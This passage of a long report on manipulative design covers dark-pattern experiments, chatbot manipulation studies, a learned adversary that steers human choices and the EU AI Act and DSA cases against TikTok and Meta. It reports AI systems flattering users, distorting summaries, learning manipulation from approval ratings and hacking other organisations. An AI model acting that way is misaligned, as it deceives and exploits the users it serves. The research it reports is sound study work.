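The writer Nir Eyal offered companies a more commercial method. *The Hooked Model*, on his blog Nir and Far, divides the use of a habit-forming product into four phases. A trigger prompts a person to open the product, and they take an action, such as scrolling. They then receive a variable reward, which is unpredictable like a slot machine's payouts. Finally, they invest something that makes the product more valuable to them, such as photographs or a list of friends. Mind Tools (2024) describes the cycle as loosely based on Fogg's model.

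A feeling can trigger the use of a product. At a talk reported by Singapore Management University, Eyal listed boredom, loneliness, fatigue, stress and anxiety as states people try to escape. Office workers, for example, check sports scores in the afternoon to avoid thinking about their discomfort. Once people habitually use a product to escape a feeling, the company no longer needs to send them notifications.

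This account resembles what Schüll's gamblers said about the machine zone. But it describes how products form habits without testing whether they do. A product could go through all four phases and still fail, and the model can't show how much the variable reward adds to a product that people already find useful.

### What a sign-up page can do

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2019; final version 2021) provides better evidence on the power of design. It reports an experiment on a sample of American adults chosen to resemble the population. After answering questions about privacy, participants read that they would receive an identity-theft protection service, free for six months and then $2.99 or $8.99 a month. The service was fictitious and nobody paid, but participants believed their money was at stake until the researchers explained the experiment at the end.

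Participants were randomly assigned to one of three designs. The neutral design offered two buttons, "Accept" and "Decline". The mild design offered a recommended "Accept" button and an "Other options" button. People who chose "Other options" had to state that they did not want to protect their data or credit history, and then give a reason. The aggressive design added a confusingly worded final question and pages of information about identity theft that people could not leave until a countdown ended.

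| Design | People who signed up | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 73 of 644 | 11.3% |
| Mild | 155 of 600 | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | 217 of 518 | 41.9% |

The mild design thus changed the decision of about one person in seven, and the aggressive design changed the decision of almost one in three. More people abandoned the aggressive version partway through, so 41.9% is somewhat too high. The price made no detectable difference, even though one fee was three times the other.

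Less educated people were significantly more susceptible than well-educated people to the mild design. Only the aggressive design left people angrier than the neutral one did. A company could therefore use the mild design to more than double its sign-ups without making its customers angrier.

Anger might not deter a company either. If all subscribers paid the same monthly fee, the aggressive design would bring in as much revenue as the mild one even if its subscribers stayed only 62% as long. That calculation ignores refunds, lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation. Luguri and Strahilevitz did not measure how long people would have stayed.

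Their second experiment tested tactics separately. Hiding important information, asking trick questions and making refusal tedious worked particularly well. These tactics work because people miss the terms, misread the question or get tired of clicking. They don't have to excite anyone, so a sensor that measured arousal could easily miss the most effective ones.

Knowing about the tactics may not protect people much. The University of Chicago's *Designed to Deceive* describes a later study by Strahilevitz, the computer scientist Marshini Chetty and the law professor Matthew Kugler. They asked people to choose the most private settings on a mock video-streaming site, but many still gave up information when the settings were confusing or hard to reach.

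### How common dark patterns are

In *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues used a program to visit shopping websites, add products to the basket and collect text along the way. They then sorted the text and checked it for dark patterns. *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022) reports that they found 1,818 examples on 1,254 of 11,286 sites, or about 11.1% of the sites. The true share was probably higher, because a text-based search misses tricks that rely on colour or layout.

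Official checks have since found higher rates. In 2024, the FTC and consumer agencies in other countries examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. The agencies reported that nearly 76% used at least one possible dark pattern and nearly 67% used more than one. A European Commission check of 399 online shops, published in 2023, looked for only three kinds of dark pattern and found at least one in 148 shops, or 37%.

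These figures don't show that dark patterns became seven times as common in five years. The 2024 check covered only subscription sellers, which have more to gain from making cancellation difficult, and human inspectors can notice things that a text search can't. A count is also a poor measure of harm, because a false claim that only two coats are left counts as much as a hidden monthly fee. Still, the tactics are clearly widespread, and the EU plans to ban some of them.

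### Dark patterns in chatbots' replies

A chatbot can produce a dark pattern with words alone. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which 34 people compared manipulative and neutral replies in invented scenarios. Participants often noticed exaggerated agreement, slanted descriptions or intrusive questions, but they sometimes accepted these as ordinary help. They also disagreed about whether to blame the company, the model or the user. The experiment had few participants and involved no real decisions, so it is better evidence of how people interpret manipulative replies than of how often such replies influence them.

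*DarkBench* (2025) tested chatbots for dark patterns by putting 660 prompts to 14 models from five companies. Other AI models judged the replies and found a dark pattern in 48% of cases on average. The rate was lowest for sycophancy, at 13%, and highest for "sneaking", at 79%. Sneaking means changing the meaning of a user's text when asked only to summarise or rephrase it.

The 48% figure comes from prompts designed to provoke dark patterns, so it is not the rate in everyday conversation. The categories also include harmful content and claims to have human feelings, which don't always benefit the company at the user's expense. A model may distort a summary simply because it summarises badly. Companies have since replaced the models tested. The farewell experiments on companion apps are stronger evidence of manipulation because they measured what people did, while the benchmark measured only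 what the models wrote.

Traditional definitions of dark patterns refer to a designer's deliberate choice, so they are as hard to apply to trained chatbots as definitions of manipulation that require intention.

### A program that learned to steer people

A program can also learn such tactics from records of people's decisions. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained such a program in two stages in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

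In the first stage, they trained a neural network to imitate people doing a simple task. From a person's earlier choices and rewards, the network estimates the probability π(a) that the person will take action a next. Training minimises

L = −Σ log π(aₜ), summed over all people and trials

where aₜ is the action the person actually took on trial t. This makes the network assign high probabilities to the choices people really made.

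In the second stage, the researchers stopped training the imitation and used it to train another network, the "adversary", because training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too many trials. The adversary controlled the rewards or the order of events, and reinforcement learning made its successful moves more likely. The researchers then tested the trained adversary on volunteers online.

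In the first task, volunteers repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right. A smiling face meant they had won one cent. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square, but over the 100 trials it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. Someone who chose the same square every time would therefore win 25 cents, whichever square it was.

The 157 volunteers chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. Simulations showed that the adversary tended to put rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one, so the volunteers never saw many of the other square's rewards. If someone tended to switch after an unrewarded choice, the adversary placed a reward on the square they had just left.

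Without an accurate model of how people learn, an adversary loses most of its influence. The adversary trained on human data achieved 76.4% against the imitation, slightly more than against real volunteers. Another, trained against a standard learning algorithm, achieved only 58.1% against the same imitation.

The second task required people to press a key for common shapes and not press it for rare ones. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and received no information about the person's responses. It placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. The 139 people who faced it made an average of 11.7 errors over 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. That is 23% more, but only about two extra errors per person.

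In the third task, a volunteer received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. One version's objective was to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a program that chose its repayments at random. Another version's objective was to equalise the two players' earnings, and it produced a smaller gap than the random program. The same method can make an exchange fairer or more exploitative, depending on the objective.

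These experiments give good evidence that a system can learn from records of people's ordinary behaviour how to steer them. But the tasks were artificial, and the volunteers were playing for very little money and had little reason to suspect or resist the program. The experiments also did not test whether the effects lasted.

### Pictures altered to fool machines

A picture can influence people slightly even if it was designed only to influence machines. Tiny changes to a photograph's pixels can make image-recognition networks misclassify it, although people normally still see the same object. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether such changes affect people at all in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*.

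In three experiments, each with almost 400 people, participants saw two altered versions of one photograph and chose which looked more like a named object, such as a cat. They had no time limit. In two of the experiments, the photograph did not show the named object, so there was no obvious answer. The maximum change to each pixel's colour values ranged from 2 to 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

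People chose the version that the networks would favour more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 points in each of the other two (95% confidence intervals). Larger pixel changes had larger effects. In one experiment, the comparison picture contained the same changes flipped from left to right, so people were probably not just reacting to visible noise.

Earlier evidence suggested the opposite. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* examined more conspicuous images from a previous experiment and found that people's agreement with machines fell almost to chance under tighter controls. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. Those tests required people to name the label a machine had given an image, while Veerabadran and colleagues used a more sensitive comparison between two nearly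 identical pictures. The small effect they found seems real, but it appeared when people had to choose between two pictures with almost no other information to guide them.

The experiments changed people's judgements about what an object resembled, not how much they wanted it. Changing those judgements is very different from making someone buy a product. A seller could probably influence customers far more by choosing a better photograph.

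### Do the effects last outside the laboratory?

Some design effects do appear in everyday use. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) gave people a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie banners they saw while browsing. Without any dark pattern, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Hiding the other options behind an extra click increased acceptance the most, while purely visual changes had smaller effects. The experiments on sign-up pages also found that making refusal laborious worked well. The result fits Fogg's model too, because an extra click makes refusing harder without making anyone more eager to share data.

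Cookie banners can easily steer people, though, because people want to get to the page and accepting has no immediate downside. Someone who notices an unexpected charge on a bank statement has a much better reason to complain.

Whether an effect needs to last depends on the decision being influenced. A subscription page has to trick a person only once, and the payments may continue for months because cancelling is a nuisance. A video feed has to hold the viewer's attention every evening, but people can become bored with its tactics or start to recognise them, so an effect measured on the first day may overstate the effect over a year.

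A learning system could also adapt when people don't respond as expected. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that an experimenter could use the new data to retrain the model that imitates them, train another adversary against it and repeat. They propose this for designing experiments, but a platform with daily records of its users could do the same. It is unknown whether users would learn faster than the system.

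Complaints and cancellations mostly discourage tactics that people notice. A company that tests many designs and drops those that drive customers away may therefore end up with subtler ones, such as the mild sign-up page or a companion app's hint that it has more to say.

A company could measure how much of the effect lasts by emailing subscribers a one-click cancel button shortly before their first payment. If people who saw the mild design cancelled much more often than those who saw the neutral one, many of the extra sign-ups were probably unwanted.

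## The EU AI Act's ban on subliminal and manipulative techniques

Some tactics that a system could learn from people's reactions may be illegal in the European Union. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans certain AI practices. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. National authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

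The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give its interpretation of both bans, with dozens of examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

### What Article 5(1)(a) requires

The ban on manipulation applies only if all of the following are true.

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
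2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. This means that it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.
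5. There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

None of these conditions mentions a bodily reaction, so a regulator would not have to prove that anyone's pulse rose.

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as content or recommendations. A conventional slot machine follows fixed rules that people wrote, so it would probably fall outside the ban, even though there is much stronger evidence that slot machines harm people than that generated video does. A hand-designed sign-up page would fall outside it for the same reason. Other laws on gambling and consumer protection still apply to both.

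The Act also exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. Scientists can therefore study how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli, and the brain-scanner experiments described earlier would not break the ban. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a platform could not rely on it to test manipulative clips on its ordinary users.

According to the Commission, manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation. One example is a system that uses background sounds or images to make users anxious, which changes their behaviour. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, for example when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to carry out a scam.

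The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques because they raise its score in training on human feedback. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval learned to manipulate in this way. The ban does not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. A company that trained a generator on viewing time and never checked for manipulation would have a weak defence, but it is unclear how much checking would be enough.

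The Commission borrows from EU consumer law to judge whether a technique distorts behaviour. Regulators need to prove only that the technique was likely to change the decision of an average person in the group it affects, not that a decision actually changed. If a system tailors its tactics so closely to individuals that an average is uninformative, regulators can consider its effect on a particular person instead.

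Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects add up. The Commission mentions addictive design that leads to anxiety, depression or insomnia, but it says the effect on each individual must be significant. If a feed made a hundred million people each lose ten minutes of sleep, the total harm would be large, but it might not meet this condition.

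### Lawful persuasion

Ordinary advertising remains legal. According to the law's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 29*), common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with other laws are not in themselves manipulative. The Commission describes persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of a person's freedom to choose. Persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason.

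The Commission's examples show how similar products can end up on different sides of the line.

| Product | Could break the ban | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour | Engages users with a humanlike character, without unhealthy attachment |
| Emotion recognition for sellers | Secretly detects when customers are most likely to buy, then offers them dearer products | Analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge to give better support |
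| Health chatbot | Pushes users into dangerous exercise | Uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking |

Another example is a music service that infers listeners' moods and recommends songs to match. The Commission considers it unlikely to cause significant harm, because people are only listening to music and the service avoids playing them too many depressing songs. The example is close to the systems that worry Khraishi and colleagues, but this service recommends existing songs and has a safeguard. A service that generated songs to keep sad people listening would need a separate assessment.

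The smoking example is harder to reconcile with protecting people's autonomy. The chatbot influences people without their noticing, and it escapes the ban because the influence is good for them. El-Sayed and colleagues would still count the hidden influence as a harm in the process, whereas the AI Act is mainly concerned with harmful outcomes.

### Age, disability and economic situation

Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, materially distorts behaviour, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. Regulators also do not have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because the law treats these groups as already less able to protect themselves.

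One of the Commission's examples is a game that analyses how each child plays and creates personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The Commission lists lost sleep, poor school results and social difficulties among the possible harms. This is the guidelines' clearest example of a closed loop that the Commission considers illegal. It resembles variable-ratio reinforcement, with the reward schedule fitted to the player.

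The list of protected groups leaves out some people whom a chatbot could easily exploit. Debt or temporary unemployment can count as an economic situation, but loneliness doesn't, because anyone may experience it. A companion app that exploited lonely adults would be banned only if it met the stricter conditions of Article 5(1)(a).

### What "subliminal" can mean

In psychology, a subliminal stimulus is one that the brain processes even though it is too brief or faint for the person to notice. The popular fear of such stimuli goes back to 1957, when the American market researcher James Vicary claimed that flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" during films at a New Jersey cinema had raised popcorn sales by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by about 18%. Vicary never published the data and admitted in 1962 that he had too little of it to mean anything. Many people now regard the study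 as an invention. In 1958, Canada's public broadcaster flashed "Phone now" 352 times during a television programme, and the number of calls did not rise.

Laboratory experiments do find small effects. In a typical experiment, a word appears for a few hundredths of a second, hidden by a pattern shown before or after it. People then sort a visible word into a category, and they are slightly faster if the hidden word was related to it. *Mechanisms of Masked Priming* (Van den Bussche et al., 2009) combined 54 such studies and found average effects of about 0.8 standard deviations when people sorted words by meaning, and about 0.5 when they read them aloud or decided whether they were real words. These are respectable effects on reaction time, but they usually fade within a second and have little to do with what people buy.

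Effects on choices are much weaker. *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* (Trappey, 1996) combined 23 experiments and found an average correlation of about 0.06. For a product that half of people choose overall, that means roughly 53% choose it after a hidden message and 47% without one. *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies* (Karremans and colleagues, 2006) found that flashing the name of a brand of iced tea made people more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty. Participants chose right after the flashes, so the result is weak evidence of what people would buy the next day.

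Hidden audio messages have done no better. Greenwald and colleagues (1991) gave volunteers self-help tapes for either memory or self-esteem and switched the labels on half of them. The hidden messages had no detectable effect, but more than a third of the volunteers believed they had improved in the area named on the label.

The Commission lists flashed images and barely audible speech as subliminal techniques. The law firm Bird & Bird points out in *Neurotechnologies Under The AI Act* that many scientists are sceptical that such messages change behaviour, but the Commission does not acknowledge these doubts when it lists them. EU law already bans subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising, as Radel-Cormann (2025) notes in *Prohibited AI practices*, so this part of the AI Act adds little for advertisers.

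The Commission also uses "subliminal" more broadly, for influence whose workings or effects a person does not notice. Its examples include drawing attention away from something and altering a user's sense of time, both of which can be done with visible material. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez et al., 2023) proposed a similar definition, partly because critics had found the narrow meaning too limited to cover most manipulation by AI. But the broad meaning can cover too much. Hardly anyone knows exactly why a feed chose the next clip, so almost any recommendation system might seem subliminal.

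### Brain interfaces

Recital 29 mentions brain interfaces and virtual reality as technologies that could make manipulation easier, because they give a system more control over what a person perceives. The Commission's example is a game played with a headset that detects brain activity. The game secretly trains the player's brain to reveal private information, such as bank details. The ban covers only harmful uses like this, not brain interfaces in general.

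The example has some basis in research. In 2012, Ivan Martinovic and colleagues used a consumer Emotiv headset to measure the P300, the brain wave that the Helsinki face experiment relied on. They showed people images of digits, banks and faces, and used the responses to guess private information, such as the first digit of a PIN, somewhat better than chance. But this is mainly a theft of information, and it does not show that a headset can make people do things they would otherwise refuse to do.

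### Why visible manipulation matters more

Content optimised for arousal is usually easy to notice. NeuroVolve's search produced expressive faces, and Lobstermania plays a chime and counts up the winnings. Making either too faint to notice would probably weaken the response, so optimising for strong reactions tends to favour noticeable material. In the experiments described earlier, the closest thing to a subliminal technique is the tiny pixel changes that Veerabadran and colleagues tested, which moved people's judgements by only a few percentage points.

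Viewers can't see how a clip was selected. A person may watch every frame without knowing that a camera recorded their reaction to the previous clip, or that thousands of other clips were tested the same way and rejected. This hidden selection fits the Act's term "purposefully manipulative" better than "subliminal".

In the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, the ban covered only subliminal techniques and required an intention to distort behaviour. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes how the final version added manipulative and deceptive techniques, as well as systems that distort behaviour even when that is not their objective. Without those changes, the ban would have missed nearly all the systems that worry critics of generators trained on bodily reactions.

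The final law also covers techniques that people know about but cannot resist, so a feed could still be illegal even if it carried the notice "this feed is designed to hold your attention."

### A film that adapts to heart rate

Suppose a cinema sells tickets to a horror film that changes with the audience's heart rates. The posters explain this, viewers put on wristbands at the door, and anyone can take theirs off.

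Whether the ban covers the film depends on the technique. The film affects viewers strongly, but they know how it works and have chosen it for that reason. Similarly, the Commission does not consider a language course manipulative when it uses subliminal techniques with its users' free and informed consent. A regulator would also struggle to find a distorted decision, since viewers chose to be frightened when they bought their tickets.

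The film might still hurt someone, such as a person with a weak heart. But Article 5(1)(a) covers harm that results from distorted behaviour, so an injury caused directly by fright would be a matter for product safety or liability law. The article could apply if the film stopped at the moment of greatest fear and offered to sell viewers something.

Medical uses have additional protection. Under Recital 29, the ban should not affect lawful treatment that meets medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent. A therapist could therefore use a program like the one that adjusted virtual spiders.

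### A feed that secretly reads faces

Suppose a video app uses the phone's front camera to estimate its users' emotions and generates clips to keep them watching, all without telling them.

The secrecy makes it fairly easy to show that the technique is manipulative, especially as the Commission already treats hidden emotion recognition for targeted sales as manipulation. The app could also distort behaviour if people watch much longer than they would with the camera off. The company could easily measure this by turning the camera off for a random group of users.

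Significant harm is the condition most likely to decide the case. Twenty extra minutes a day comes to about 120 hours a year, but a regulator might not consider that lost leisure a significant harm to an adult. The social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues is evidence that people use some apps more than they want to, but would not be enough to prove significant harm. The regulator would need evidence of harm such as lost sleep, depression or neglected work, and would have to show that the app contributed to it.

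A feed used by children would be easier to ban. Regulators could use Article 5(1)(b), and the Commission thinks a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children. Secretly filming people's faces would probably violate EU privacy law, whether or not it harmed them.

### A gambling app with a wearable

A gambling app could read skin conductance and pulse from a wristband and learn when to show a near miss so that the player keeps betting.

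Significant harm would be relatively easy to establish for heavy gamblers, because losses appear in their accounts. The technique also looks manipulative, since it exploits a mistaken feeling of having almost won. The causal link is harder to establish. Near misses seem to increase the urge to play, but the experiments described earlier did not show that they make people play longer. Nobody has tested whether timing them with a wearable works better. Skin conductance can also take longer to respond than a video slot spin lasts, so it would be hard for the app to match a reaction to the spin that caused it.

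If the company built the app to make people bet against their better judgement, that objective alone might satisfy the condition on distortion. The regulator would still need a plausible link between the near misses and the harm. The best evidence would come from the company's own records. If they showed that players bet 20% more when the app timed the near misses than when it showed the same number at random, the link would be hard to deny.

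Article 5(1)(b) might also protect some players. The Commission gives heavy debt as an example of an economic situation that can make people vulnerable, and an app that recognised indebted players and targeted them would be much harder to defend.

### Rules on reading emotions

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It applies to inferences from biometric data, which the Commission takes to include faces, voices, typing patterns, heartbeats and EEG. A call centre may track anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees' voices. A school may use eye tracking to catch cheating but not to measure students' interest or arousal.

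This ban would not affect the film, the feed or the gambling app, because people don't use them as workers or students. Where emotion recognition is not banned, the AI Act classifies it as high-risk, so providers must assess risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed these duties by 16 months, to December 2027.

Under Article 50(3), companies that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The Omnibus gave existing generators more time to add machine-readable marks to their output but, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, did not postpone the other duties. The secret feed would therefore probably break the law even if nobody could prove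 significant harm. The maximum fine is lower, at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

These rules may not cover a generator trained directly to raise a person's heart rate. The Act defines an emotion recognition system by its purpose, which is to identify or infer emotions or intentions, and this generator would never have to label anyone as excited or afraid. Its maker could argue that it recognises no emotions and only responds to a number. A court might reject that argument, since the Commission wants the concept of emotion interpreted broadly and includes emotional arousal in its examples. The maker of a feed that learned only from viewing time and taps would have a better case, because the feed would not need to measure the viewer's body.

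### Harmful manipulation by general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Commission counts harmful manipulation among these risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control and chemical or biological incidents.

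Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Companies that follow it must test for this risk before release, so the code can address manipulation earlier than Article 5, which requires evidence about a particular practice.

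But the code seems better suited to political propaganda than to a feed that keeps individuals up late. Its chapter on systemic risks, which covers manipulation, applies only to the most powerful models, so a small model trained to rewrite adverts or generate short clips would probably fall outside it. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the law.

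Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). McNeil reports that the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office to monitor companies.

### Too high a threshold, or terms too vague?

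Some critics think the conditions in Article 5(1)(a) are too hard to meet. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that manipulation can do harm gradually, without any single event being serious enough to count. The final preamble addresses this by including harms that accumulate over time, but it doesn't make them easier to prove. To show that a year of viewing caused a person's depression, a regulator would have to rule out many other causes.

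Unlike the AI Act, consumer law does not require significant harm. It bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices that are likely to change a customer's decision. A companion app that pressured users to stay when they said goodbye might be easier to challenge under consumer law if the pressure affected a purchase or subscription. The farewell experiments showed a clear change in behaviour, but an extra minute and a half of chat would fall far short of significant harm.

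Other critics object that the terms are vague. The Act does not define "subliminal techniques", "purposefully manipulative techniques" or "significant harm". The Future of Privacy Forum describes the threshold as high and says that some of its elements are highly subjective, such as whether a technique influenced a person's values or opinions.

The two problems can make each other worse. A cautious company might drop a harmless product because it can't tell what the ban covers, while an aggressive one might carry on because it expects regulators to struggle to prove a case. The Commission also says the bans should be interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high, at 7% of turnover. That is fair to companies, but regulators will probably have to rely on other laws for most cases.

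The high threshold has a purpose, because films, songs, novels and adverts all try to move people, and a law that banned any strong emotional influence would threaten much of culture. A better compromise might be to keep the threshold for an outright ban but require large platforms to run the kind of comparison described for the feed, with and without personal optimisation, and give regulators the results. Courts could then consider measured effects instead of debating descriptive terms.

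### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It weakened no existing ban, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and it extended the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 from eight to ten. The additions, which took effect on 2 December 2026, cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, they carry the same maximum fine as manipulation. Both additions protect the people shown in the images, so they do not change the rules on manipulating viewers.

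National authorities enforce Article 5, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. In many countries, several authorities share enforcement. An Irish bill published in February 2026, for example, would divide it among the central bank, the media regulator, the data protection authority and a body that handles workplace disputes. A gambling app that used a wearable could concern more than one of them.

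In early 2026, a year after the bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under them. By September, the Danish digital agency had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, which included the telemarketing industry (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The following month, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on a case involving AI laboratories. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that summer involved models hacking other organisations, not manipulating users.

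## Rules and lawsuits on addictive design

Some laws directly regulate features and objectives, such as endless feeds or ranking systems optimised for viewing time. Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, they don't require proof of manipulation. The EU already has one such law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), and the European Commission proposed two more in autumn 2026. In the United States, a jury has ordered Meta and Google to pay damages over the design of their apps, and California restricts personalised feeds for minors.

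### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the risks that their design and algorithms create, including risks to users' wellbeing, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. A company can therefore break the law by assessing a risk badly, even if nobody can trace a particular person's depression to its app. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

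The Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings on these grounds in 2026.

| Findings | What the Commission objects to | Changes it wants |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, February | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks (including at night), adapt the recommendation system |
| Meta, July | The same features on Instagram and Facebook | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add real breaks, make recommendations "less engagement-oriented" |
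| TikTok, November | Repeated recommendation of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image | Stop using viewing time to recommend videos, rely more on stated preferences, improve user controls, test the algorithm regularly |

The European Commission says in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that the constant supply of new videos puts users into "autopilot mode" and may reduce their self-control. The Commission also accuses TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and considers the app's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

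Meta could face a fine of about $12 billion, based on its 2025 turnover of roughly $201 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in The Next Web. It can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the case contestable. Article 35 lists changes to design and recommendation algorithms among the possible measures, but it doesn't name infinite scroll or autoplay. It also leaves companies some choice about how to reduce a risk.

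The November findings concern what the Commission calls the "rabbit hole effect". *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They focused on videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control.

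The Commission keeps some testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outsiders can't fully check its evidence. TikTok's published evidence is also weak. Tech Policy Press' *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) examines the company's 2025 risk assessment, which rates the risks of online engagement as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. TikTok supported the lower rating with figures on videos it had removed. But its main safeguard, dispersion, is meant to break up runs of similar videos that the rules allow, so removal figures don't measure whether it works.

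TikTok may have better data on whether safeguards work. Martin describes a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which found that the company had left a control group of about 10% of its users without safeguards against repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A single death can't show what the safeguards would have changed, but comparing the whole control group with other users could show whether they reduced repeated exposure, and perhaps whether they reduced harm.

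### Taking viewing time out of the objective

Commission officials said the November case was the first in which EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendation system. To see how this differs from a rule on scrolling, suppose a feed ranks each video by

score = aW + bL + cS

where W is the predicted viewing time, L is the predicted chance of a like or share, and S measures how well the video fits what the user has explicitly asked for. A platform could add breaks and end infinite scroll without changing a, b or c. The November demand would set a to zero and raise c.

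According to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026), the Commission found that TikTok gave viewing time priority over users' choices to see less of something. Someone who watches a weight-loss video to the end and then presses "not interested" might therefore still be shown similar videos. The conflict resembles the gap between wanting and liking, since viewing time reflects how strongly the video drew the person in and the button reflects what they think of it.

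Removing viewing time would also leave a platform with much less data. The platform records a viewing time for every clip, but if people reacted to eight-second clips as rarely as users of Meta's chatbot left hearts, it would collect only about one reaction every two hours. People probably press buttons more often on a video app, but a generator trained only on explicit reactions would still learn more slowly.

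Stated preferences can also mislead, as OpenAI found when users' ratings favoured a flattering version of ChatGPT. If b stays above zero, a company could rely more heavily on likes and shares, which partly reflect the same pull. Regulators would therefore have to check how the feed behaves after the change, not just which signals it uses.

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

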